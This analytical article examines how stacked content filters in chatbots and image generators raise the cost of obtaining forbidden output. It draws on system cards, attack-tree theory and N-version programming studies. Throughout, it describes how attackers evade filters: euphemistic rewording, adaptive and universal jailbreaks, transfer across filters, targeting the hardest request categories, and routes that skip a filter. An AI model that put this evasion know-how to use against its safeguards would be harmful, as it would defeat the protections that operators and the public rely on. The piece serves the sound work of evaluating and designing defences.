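# The evasion cost of stacked content filters in generative AI systems

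## What is a stack of content filters, and what does it cost to get past one?

A content filter is a component of a generative AI service that blocks requests or outputs that appear to break the service's content policy. Companies that run chatbots and image generators usually place several filters or other safeguards in sequence, and the user receives the text or picture only if every one of them lets it through. Each safeguard is a *stage*, and the whole sequence is a *stack*. The *evasion cost* is the attempts, time, skill, computing power, accounts, or loss of output quality it takes to obtain forbidden content despite the stack.

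Developers stack filters so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI checks finished videos from its Sora 2 generator in case a user has already got round the checks on the prompt (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general case for stacking on the grounds that no single technique guarantees enough safety. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sum up the usual reasoning as "if one detector misses, another may catch", and complain that hardly anyone has measured whether the detectors miss different things.

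### One request through an image service

Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic picture of a bloody street fight, and the service forbids such pictures. A prompt filter checks the request first. The simplest kind compares the words against a list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky image prompts, uses about 20 terms for most categories and 440 for logos. Other prompt filters turn the text into a numerical encoding and classify that, or measure how close it is to the encodings of known harmful concepts. All of these filters run before the picture exists, so they have to judge the prompt alone, and suspicious words are an unreliable sign of whether the picture will be bloody.

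If the prompt passes, it reaches the chat model that calls the image generator for the user. The developer has trained this model to refuse certain requests, and when it refuses, it doesn't call the generator. Unlike a filter on a single prompt, the chat model can take the earlier conversation into account, but it also runs before the image exists. The order of these two stages varies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a service in which the chat model comes first and the prompt filter checks the call to the generator.

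A safeguard can also act while the image is being generated. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image-safety tools, tests two safeguards of this kind. One attaches a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt. The other steers the picture away from harmful concepts as the generator turns random noise into an image. Both change the picture rather than block it, so the user may receive a street fight without the blood.

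The image filter comes last and is the only stage that examines the finished picture, which is what the policy is about. However, the picture alone may not show its purpose. The same realistic picture of a real person might serve as satire or as part of a fraud. OpenAI concedes, for its video generator, that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers do not easily detect it. Uploaded pictures create another gap, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a check that analyses the photograph and the instruction together.

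### The same sequence around a chatbot

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough. The developer uses a typical stack of filters. An input classifier checks every request and immediately rejects those it flags as harmful. The remaining requests go to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful ones, and the model answers or declines. An output classifier then reviews the request and the answer together.

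The input classifier must predict from the question alone what the answer will contain. The output classifier reads both the question and the answer, so it can catch an answer that would look innocent alone, such as a bare list of quantities. Either classifier may be a *guard model*, a separate language model trained or prompted to sort acceptable from unacceptable text. Some stacks also include a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. A probe that runs on the prompt can use the chatbot's own encoding of the request, which no outside filter can access, but it runs before there is an answer to read.

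Each of these stages evaluates a single exchange, so it can miss a pattern across exchanges, such as one user making fifty suspicious requests in a week. The design by Clymer and colleagues responds to such patterns by suspending the user's account, then banning the user.

### Passing a filter and getting the content

Studies of filters report several different rates, which readers easily confuse. For example, a tester might send 100 forbidden and 100 acceptable requests to a service with a prompt filter and an output filter. For each forbidden request, the tester records what each filter would have decided, even if the other had already blocked it.

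| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, prompt filter | Forbidden requests that this filter lets through | 20 of 100 |
| Bypass rate, output filter | Outputs of those requests that this filter lets through | 10 of 100 |
| Joint bypass rate | Cases that both filters let through | 5 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | Forbidden requests that end in harmful output for the user | 2 of 100 |
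| False refusals | Acceptable requests that get no answer because a stage blocked them or the model declined | 6 of 100 |

Five cases passed both filters, but only two gave the attacker a harmful answer. In the other three, the model declined, misunderstood, or produced something harmless, and the output filter rightly let it pass. The gap between bypass rate and attack success can be much wider. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 plainly worded harmful prompts past a filter that looks for odd strings of characters. The filter blocked none of them, a bypass rate of 100%, but attack success was only 7% because the model rarely gave a harmful answer to a plain request.

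Image generators show the same thing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company generated 3,112 images from prompts it had written to produce violations. Its automated grader found that 685 of the images (22%) broke the policy. Of those 685, the prompt stage would have missed 156, the image stage would have missed 87, and 27 would have passed both. The joint bypass rate is therefore 3.9% of the violating images, or 0.9% of all the images, and a comparison between two services is valid only if it uses the same denominator for both.

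A filter's bypass rate also depends on the requests it faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. At the same threshold, it blocked every prompt from one automated attack and none from another. Their guard model, by contrast, blocked between 96% and 98% of prompts under every kind of attack in that comparison.

Studies also need a way to judge whether an output is harmful. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Most studies use a yes-or-no verdict, usually from another language model, and these graders are not fully consistent. The one that Alotaibi and Ahmed used gave different verdicts in 4.7% of the pairs in which it received an identical prompt twice. An error of that size matters little when one stage admits 3% of attacks and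 another admits 70%, but it matters a good deal when the two rates differ by a few percentage points.

Adding a layer to the stack can also increase false refusals. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its prompt and output filters, the share of test conversations without a violating image rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while false refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. The conversations came from testers who were trying to break the system, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

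### What the attacker pays

The most direct measure of evasion cost is time. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring testers to attack the safeguards and plotting each tester's hours against the number of forbidden requests fulfilled. The plot also counts lost accounts as time. Because actually banning testers would waste their days, the organisers tell a tester when a ban would have occurred and add hours to that tester's total. A separate team that tries to get round the service's identity checks determines how many hours to add for each ban.

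Attempts and computing power matter most when a program carries out the attack, but even then the choice of method matters more than the amount of either. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two automated attacks on the same guard model. The second used one thirtieth of the first's search budget but got 19% of its requests through, compared with 3% for the first. A developer who judged the guard model by the first attack would have greatly overestimated how hard it was to evade. Skill is harder to measure, but it mattered here because someone had to know which attack to try.

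A *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse, can also make the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and measured drops in accuracy of up to 92% on mathematics questions. That figure is now dated. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the developer Anthropic, and only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. This part of the evasion cost seems to shrink as models improve, regardless of the filters.

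A new stage can raise one of these costs without changing another. An attacker who gets banned loses accounts and hours, but the answer they eventually get is as good as before. Zhu and colleagues also found that, for the strongest attack they tested, versions that evaded the filter more thoroughly did not degrade the answers any further. A stricter filter could force a longer search without making the resulting answers less useful.

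How much a filter stage slows an attacker also depends on whether a successful attack can be reused. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a fixed procedure that turns any forbidden question into one the model will answer as if it had no safeguards. Once an attacker has found one, a stage that doubled the time to the first success adds almost nothing to the time needed for the fiftieth, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The attacker's resources matter too. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) points out that attackers differ in skill, money, access and appetite for risk, so the cheapest attack overall may be out of reach for someone without special equipment. The novice Clymer and colleagues describe has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A stage that stops this person altogether might hardly slow a well-funded group.

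### The hardest stage sets the floor

Schneier's method draws an attack as a tree of subgoals, which can combine in two ways. If the subgoals are alternatives, as when a thief can either pick the lock of a safe or cut it open, the attack costs only as much as the cheapest one. If the attacker needs all of them, their costs add up. A stack of filters is the second case, because any one filter can block the request. The common remark that a stack of defences is only as strong as its weakest stage is therefore wrong for filters in sequence, though it holds for alternatives.

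Adding an easy stage to a stack doesn't make a hard stage easier, so getting past the whole stack is at least as hard as getting past its hardest stage. In the seven-stage stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed built around a small open chatbot, one stage was much stronger than the rest. Under their main attack, six of the stages, each tested alone, left attack success between 65% and 75%, close to the 74% seen with no safeguard. The seventh, a guard model, brought it down to 3% on its own. With the guard model in place, the full stack kept attack success close to zero.

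The rule assumes that each stage only passes or blocks what it receives. A stage that rewrites the prompt changes what the next stage receives, and could in principle make that next stage's task harder. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same components in a different order as a different system.

The proverb does hold in two situations. The first is when a route avoids the other stages. Schneier's example is the e-mail encryption program PGP, where an attacker who can record the passphrase as the owner types it doesn't need to break the cipher, so a longer key doesn't help. An image service has the same problem if an editing function sends instructions to the generator without passing them through the prompt filter, because the image filter is then the only filter on that route.

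The other situation is *transfer*, in which an input that evades one stage also evades another that the attacker never targeted. Tests that only attack a stage directly can overstate how hard it is to evade, because inputs made with little effort against an easier stage may also get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed note, from older research on combined classifiers, that an attacker who targets a property all the classifiers share defeats the whole set with the effort needed to defeat one.

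There are three candidate answers to how far the number of attempts needed to get past the whole stack exceeds the lower bound. Suppose a stack has two stages, and one attempt in 10 gets past the first and one in 50 gets past the second. An attacker would need an average of 10 attempts to get past the first stage alone and 50 to get past the second alone.

Stacking two filters may multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the filters' chances of failure multiply if they fail independently, meaning that one filter's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it. One attempt in 500 then passes both, so the attacker needs 500 attempts on average.

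The costs of the stages may instead add. An attacker who can solve the first stage and keep that solution while working on the second needs about 10 attempts for the first and 50 for the second, or about 60 in all. This is Schneier's rule for combining the costs of steps that are all necessary.

The number of attempts needed may also stay close to the number for the hardest stage alone. If nearly everything that gets past the second stage would also get past the first, the attacker needs little more than 50 attempts, and the first stage adds almost nothing. A third stage as hard as the second makes the estimates differ much more. The attacker would need 25,000 attempts if the numbers for each stage multiply, 110 if they add, and still about 50 if the same inputs defeat all three stages.

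## When do two filters multiply that cost, and when do they not?

A second filter can multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs, add to it or hardly change it, depending on whether the inputs that get past one filter also get past the other and whether the attacker can keep a partial success. For example, suppose a prompt filter lets through 5% of attempts at a forbidden request and an output filter lets through 2%. Suppose also that the model answers whatever reaches it, so an attempt that passes both filters yields the content.

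### Three rules for the same two filters

An attacker who works blind sends a new rewording each time and gets the same refusal whichever filter blocked it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. (The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start over, so the average N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N.) The prompt filter alone, which an attempt gets past with probability 0.05, would take an average of 20 attempts, and the output filter alone, with probability 0.02, would take 50. If the two fail independently, an attempt gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. Half of attackers would succeed within 693 attempts, but one in twenty would still be trying after almost 3,000.

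If the attacker can see when an attempt has got past the prompt filter, they can keep the part of the wording that worked and vary the rest. The first filter then takes about 20 attempts and the second about 50 more, or 70 in all. The bypass rates haven't changed and the filters still fail independently, but the attacker no longer has to get past both in the same attempt. A safe with two four-digit codes works the same way. A thief needs at most 20,000 tries if the safe confirms each code separately, but up to 100 million if it responds only when both are right.

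This is also why costs are added in Schneier's attack trees when every step is necessary. Each step has its own cost, and a completed step stays complete. A burglar who has paid for a copied key still has it after entering the wrong alarm code. If every failure at the output filter undid the first step, the attacker would have to get past the prompt filter 50 times on average, at 20 attempts each, which brings the total back to 1,000. Many real attacks probably fall between these two cases. For example, changing the wording to satisfy the output filter may undo the disguise that got past the prompt filter. If that happens in one out of ten failures at the output filter, the average is about 170 attempts. Services also differ in how much they reveal about which stage blocked an attempt.

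Under full overlap, the prompt filter blocks nothing that the output filter would miss, and the attacker needs only 50 attempts.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe a case in which either of the last two rules can apply. The internet's directory of names depends on 13 root servers, and an attacker may want to corrupt all of them without anyone noticing. If each server has its own well-chosen password, guessing all 13 takes 13 times the effort of guessing one. If a single flaw opens a back door in every server, corrupting the other twelve takes almost no extra effort. Even with separate passwords, the effort adds rather than multiplies. If one password takes 1,000 guesses, thirteen take 13,000, far fewer than 1,000 to the 13th power.

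### Between independence and full overlap

Most pairs of filters presumably fail together more often than chance would predict and less often than they could. The failure correlation φ measures where a pair lies. It enters the joint bypass rate through a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed give as an exact identity for two filters judging the same input:

joint bypass rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

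The formula follows from scoring each filter 1 when it lets an input through and 0 when it blocks it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both filters let the input through, so the average of that product is the joint bypass rate. This average equals the product of the two individual bypass rates plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is φ times the product of the scores' standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For bypass rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the product of the standard deviations is about 0.0305.

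| Failure correlation φ | Joint bypass rate | Average attempts if every attempt is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| −0.033 | 0 | No attempt succeeds |
| 0 | 0.00100 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.00192 | 522 |
| 0.10 | 0.00405 | 247 |
| 0.30 | 0.01015 | 98 |
| 0.62 | 0.02000 | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.03 nearly halves the number of attempts needed to pass both filters, and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by nine tenths. The effect is proportionally larger for strict filters, because the product p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the square root does. If two filters each let through 0.1%, a φ of 0.1 makes the joint rate about 100 times p₁p₂. If they each let through 30%, the same φ only raises the joint rate from 0.090 to 0.111.

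Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second filter is still useful when the correlation is positive, as long as it blocks something the first lets through. At φ = 0.3, the prompt filter still blocks about half of what the output filter would miss, so the attacker needs 98 attempts instead of 50. Multiplying the rates would have predicted a twentyfold increase rather than a doubling.

The table stops at 0.62 because φ can't go higher for this pair. The prompt filter fails two and a half times as often as the output filter, so the two can't fail on exactly the same inputs. Even at maximum overlap, the prompt filter lets through another 3% of inputs that the output filter blocks, which keeps φ below 1. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions, gives the ceiling as √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller failure rate,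 and reports each φ as a share of its ceiling. Without that adjustment, a reader could take 0.6 for a moderate correlation, when it means these two filters' failures overlap almost as much as they can.

### Why separately built filters fail together

Separate teams, code and training data do not guarantee that two filters will fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini recall that early writers on fault-tolerant software had independent teams build independent versions in the hope that these would fail independently, and only the last use of the word "independent" has a statistical definition.

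Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They were studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority output. An input's difficulty, θ, is the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. If two programs are drawn independently at random from this population, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The two programs' failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

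They illustrate the result with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

Suppose two filters each let through 9% of the more difficult half of requests and 1% of the other half, and fail independently within each half. Each filter has an overall bypass rate of 0.05, so multiplication predicts a joint rate of 0.0025. The actual joint rate is the average of 0.0081 and 0.0001, which is 0.0041. The difference of 0.0016 equals the variance in each filter's bypass rate between the two halves. The joint rate is 64% higher than predicted, even though the correlation between the filters' failures is only 0.034.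 Adding more filters of this kind increases the relative error because nearly all the requests that get through all of them come from the difficult half. Five such filters would let through more than nine times as much as multiplication predicts.

Filters tend to fail together when some requests are harder to catch than others, whatever the average difficulty. Two poor filters that each let through 40% of every kind of request can fail independently, but two excellent filters that fail only on the same rare kind of request do not. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. A vote among five such programs cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas independent failures would cut it by more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume the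 distribution of difficulty behind these figures because almost no data existed.

Adding programs to a majority vote can also make it less reliable. On inputs where most programs fail, additional programs make a wrong majority more likely, and Eckhardt and Lee construct cases in which this makes the whole system worse. An extra stage in a stack can't do that harm if it only passes or blocks.

Their model draws every program from one population, so an input is equally difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that using different development methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. With two kinds of filter, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the first filter lets through 9% of one half of the requests and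 1% of the other, and the second does the reverse, the joint rate is 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 in both halves. Independent filters with the same 5% average would have a joint rate of 0.0025, so a designer can do better than independence.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements, but Knight and Leveson published some in 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The organisers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not weed out the faults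 they shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. According to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the expected number of inputs with shared failures would be 127 if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance.

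Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. φ for those failures is only 0.40, but that is the highest value possible when the failure rates are so unequal. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom can't explain them.

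The result angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were developed casually in a classroom, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend, and that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

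Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of the inputs on which programs failed together. The two counts can differ a lot, because faults in unrelated parts of two programs may make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's short specification deliberately left out algorithms to give programmers more freedom, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many. They also cited a later NASA-led study, in which one of the critics took part. It used 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

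The reply seems to settle the narrow question of whether the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that they were not, and only for one application. Redundancy still helped substantially in their data. A vote among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program, but independent failures would have reduced the rate to roughly 0.0001%.

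The pattern holds for programs that language models write. According to The Shape of Code, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents from five vendors, which produced 69 programs from the original specification. Among the Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 426 of a million inputs, compared with 6 expected if the programs failed independently. For Rust, the count was 424 compared with an expected 6, and for Python it was 424 compared with an expected 57.

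How far this applies to content filters depends on the filters. A prompt filter and an image filter examine different things, so their difficult cases may differ more than those of programs written to one specification. Two guard models that different companies trained to detect the same kinds of harmful text are much more like the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

### From a set of requests to tries on one request

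Converting a joint bypass rate into a number of attempts requires assuming that each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of requests. An attacker usually wants one particular thing and keeps asking for it, so the resulting number can be very inaccurate.

In the earlier example, two filters each let through 9% of one half of the requests and 1% of the other. If rewordings of any single request pass or fail independently at the two filters, an attacker with a request in the first half succeeds on 0.81% of attempts and needs about 123 on average, while one with a request in the second half needs 10,000. The mean of these two figures is about 5,060, but the pooled joint pass rate of 0.0041 suggests 244. An attacker would average 244 attempts only by switching to a random new request after every failure. The filters' pass rates multiply exactly on each request, and the correlation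 between the filters comes entirely from pooling easy and difficult requests.

In an extreme case, each filter always gives the same verdict on a given request, however it is worded. Under full overlap, 2% of requests then succeed at the first attempt and the rest never do, so the figure of 50 attempts applies to no one. The opposite error is also possible, because two filters might show no correlation over a thousand plainly worded requests and still share a blind spot that lets one trick of wording get any of those requests past both.

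Alotaibi and Ahmed identify another confusion, which comes from how testers often collect data. A tester attacks each filter separately, notes which requests get through, and correlates the two lists. But a request usually needs a different prompt to get past each filter. A prompt has to be fluent to pass a filter for improbable text, and fluency doesn't help against a guard model that classifies meaning. The two lists can therefore agree perfectly even though no single prompt passes both filters. They show which topics an attacker can get past each filter, but the identity for the joint rate requires both filters to be run on the same prompt. Even a correlation over identical prompts doesn't predict how well an attacker will do after adapting to the whole stack. To measure the evasion cost in attempts, testers have to attack the whole stack and count the attempts for each request.

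### Expressing a joint rate as a number of independent stages

Joint bypass rates are hard to compare between stacks whose filters differ in strictness. Yang proposes converting them into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent stages that would produce the observed joint rate if each had the stack's typical bypass rate. The typical rate is the geometric mean g, which for 0.02 and 0.05 is √0.001, or 0.0316. Since n independent stages with rate g would have a joint rate of gⁿ, the number follows by taking logarithms:

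n = ln(joint bypass rate) / ln(g)

Independent failures give exactly 2 for this pair. A correlation (φ) of 0.3 gives 1.33, equivalent to one and a third typical filters. Full overlap gives 1.13 rather than 1 because the output filter alone is stricter than the geometric mean, g. This floor, ln(smallest rate)/ln(g), rises as the filters' rates move apart, so Yang reports it beside every result and also rescales the result from 0 (full overlap) to 1 (independence). On that scale, a φ of 0.3 gives 0.23.

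The number measures how separate the filters' failures are, but it is a poor measure of how strong the stack is. Two filters that independently let through half of all attacks score 2, even though a quarter of attacks get past both. Two identical filters that each let through 1% score only 1, but they are far harder to beat because only 1% of attacks get past both.

Small tests also make the measure imprecise. If the prompt filter and output filter fail independently, 500 test requests will produce an average of 0.5 joint failures, so testers will most likely see none. They can then conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint rate is below about 0.6%, which corresponds to at least 1.48 layers. The stricter the filters are, the more requests it takes to tell independence from a modest overlap. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical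 Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

Yang found that two language-model judges scored well below a judge paired with a fixed set of rules. He tested fixed collections of actions, with no attacker adapting to the filters, so he warns that even a good score, near 2, does not show that a pair would stop someone who targets what both filters miss.

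### What changes when an opponent chooses the inputs

The argument for stacking filters is that when failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance that every filter fails shrinks quickly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. Security practitioners have long made a looser version of this claim. Nokia's *Belts and Suspenders* (2007), an abstract from its research arm, recommends different security controls because they "can multiply the effectiveness" of protection. Stacking can also help when failures aren't fully independent. Separately written programs that failed together far more often than independence would predict still did much better in combination than alone. A designer who picks filters with opposite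 weaknesses can in principle make joint failures even rarer than they would be under independence.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* also covers the case sceptics have in mind, in which all ten safeguards fail on exactly the same occasions. They then fail together one time in ten, and nine of them are useless. In security, the usual objection is that an attacker who can defeat one system can easily defeat a second copy of it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this depends on the threat, even for copies. Fires and hardware faults at the internet's 13 root servers are close to independent, so their chance of disabling all 13 is negligible. Physically attacking every site takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. An attacker who floods servers with traffic from hijacked computers can probably reach all of them if they can reach one. A subtler attacker might need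 to corrupt only one server to mislead the rest, so extra servers would give that attacker more targets.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks because the system's owner doesn't know what will come next or when, even if the attacker does. Some security engineers reject any use of probabilities for such attacks, but the argument seems right, and it justifies using them to compare designs. It doesn't justify using the same probabilities as for accidents, because the formula for the joint failure rate weights each kind of attack by how often it occurs, and the attackers decide how often that is. Once they find a gap, they may return to it until someone closes it.

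For the two filters that share a difficult half, a test with an even mix of requests gives a joint rate of 0.0041. An attacker who can choose will send only requests from the difficult half, where the joint rate is 0.0081. The relevant figure is therefore the joint rate for the worst category the attacker can use, not the average over a test set. For the filters with opposite weaknesses, the joint rate is 0.0009 in both halves, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing.

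Littlewood and Strigini therefore want evaluators to measure each detector separately for each type of attack. If difficulty hardly varies within a type, evaluators can multiply the two failure rates for that type, then average the products across types. If that assumption looks doubtful, the smaller of the two rates for each type is still an upper limit on how often both detectors fail, even if their failures aren't independent. For the filters with opposite weaknesses, this limit is 0.01, a fifth of either filter's overall rate.

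They also conclude that the two best intrusion detectors are not necessarily the best pair. The same can be true of content filters. Suppose an operator has a filter that lets through 9% of one half of the requests and 1% of the other, and can add either a second filter with the same profile or a weaker one that lets through 2% of the first half and 12% of the second. The weaker filter has an overall bypass rate of 7% instead of 5%, so an operator comparing the filters individually would reject it. But adding it lowers the joint bypass rate to 0.15%, while adding the stronger filter lowers it only to 0.41%. An attacker who picks the more favourable half needs about 556 attempts to get past the pair with the weaker filter and about 123 to get past the pair with the stronger one.

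## What does an image filter add after a text filter?

An image filter checks the picture itself, so it should catch many forbidden pictures whose prompts got past the text filter. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test in which the image stage would have stopped 129 of the 156 violating pictures that the prompt stage missed. How much harder this makes evasion depends on how the text filter changes the prompts that reach the generator, and on whether the attacker wants one picture or many.

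### How the first stage changes the second stage's work

An image filter can catch forbidden scenes that a text filter misses because the prompt describes them in innocent words. For example, a euphemism for blood may get a prompt past the text filter, but the picture still shows blood. The image filter fails when the forbidden part of the scene is small or unusual, or when the filter lacks the knowledge to recognize what it means.

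The text filter removes the requests that are easiest to recognise from their wording, so the image filter receives a skewed sample of forbidden pictures. If the pictures from the removed requests would also have been the easiest to recognise, the image filter misses a larger share of the pictures it receives. A tester who measures it on pictures from all the prompts will then overestimate how well it works behind a text filter. The bias could also run the other way. Some prompts may get through because they describe an explicit scene in unfamiliar words, and their pictures may be as easy to catch as any.

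Rewording a prompt can also change the picture. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "over-detoxification" for wording that gets past the filters but no longer produces the forbidden scene, such as when an attacker wants an assault and gets a tense stand-off.

In that case, the text filter has lowered the quality of the attacker's pictures rather than increased the number of attempts needed. The attacker needs a wording mild enough to pass and explicit enough to work, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a stronger filter narrows this range. The pictures produced by this narrower range of wordings are probably close to the edge of the policy, where an image filter is least reliable. A strict text filter could therefore make successful attacks rarer while making the image filter appear less effective on the violations that remain.

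### The same pictures judged by each stage

ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, runs classifiers on each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about content policy, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the generator, and later checks the finished picture. (Using one monitor for both input and output may create an overlap of its own.)

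To test these stages, OpenAI had a grader model judge each picture ten times and used the consensus to decide which pictures broke the policy. It evaluated both stages on the same violating pictures, so the results show how well each stage works separately and how often both miss the same picture. OpenAI ran the test in standard mode and in a thinking mode, in which the image model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

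| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the prompt stage | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by the image stage | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected to be missed by both under independence | 20 | 56 |

The two stages' failures are nearly independent. In standard mode, both stages missed 27 pictures, compared with the 20 expected if their failures were independent, which gives a failure correlation (φ) of about 0.08. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. The image stage missed 17% of the pictures whose prompts had passed the first stage and 11% of those whose prompts it would have blocked, so the selection effect runs in the expected direction. In thinking mode, the miss rates are 24% and 22%, and φ is only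 0.02. On Yang's scale, where two independent stages score 2, the pair scores 1.83 multiplication-equivalent layers in standard mode and 1.96 in thinking mode.

The same counts show how each stage changes the number of pictures an attacker must generate to get a violation. In standard mode, one picture in 4.5 would be a violation with no filters, one in 20 with the prompt stage alone, one in 36 with the image stage alone, and one in 115 with both. In thinking mode, the corresponding figures are one in 15, 29, 65 and 120. Adding the image stage after the prompt stage therefore multiplies the number of pictures per violation by nearly 6 in standard mode and by about 4 in thinking mode. These figures are averages over a mixed set of prompts and do not predict the result for any particular picture.

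The two modes end up almost equally safe, but thinking mode relies more on the model and less on the filters. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, and only 6.7% of its pictures broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The filters caught 87.5% of the remaining violations, down from 96.1% in standard mode. The prompts were the same in both modes, so the model had probably already dealt with the more obvious requests and left the filters with the harder ones. The prompt stage's bypass rate more than doubled, although OpenAI mentions no difference in the filter. Comparing only the filters' catch rates would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that thinking mode let more violations through.

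The test is limited by its fixed prompts, since nobody reworded a prompt after a block. It also depends on the grader, which, like the image monitor, is an AI model. If both mistake some of the same violating pictures for safe ones, those pictures are missing from the 685, and more than 27 violations got through. Human review of a sample of the pictures graded safe would help to check this, but OpenAI reports none for this test.

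### Tests that separate less

The earlier tests of GPT-4o's image generator, from March 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI isolated the chat model's effect by adding the model's refusals to the prompt and output blocking, but it tested the text and image filters together, so the results don't show what either filter contributes.

| Source of the test requests | Share without unsafe output, before and after adding refusals | Share of acceptable requests served, before and after |
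|---|---|---|
| Human testers trying to break the system | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Prompts modelled on real use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

The chat model removed more than a third of the unsafe outcomes that remained in the human testers' set, about a fifth of those from synthetic conversations, and only 4% of those from the realistic prompts, so the benefit of adding this stage varied about eightfold across test sets. Violent, abusive or hateful pictures account for much of the effect. On the human testers' requests in that category, the share without unsafe output rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, but the share of acceptable requests served fell from 91.7% to 79.5%.

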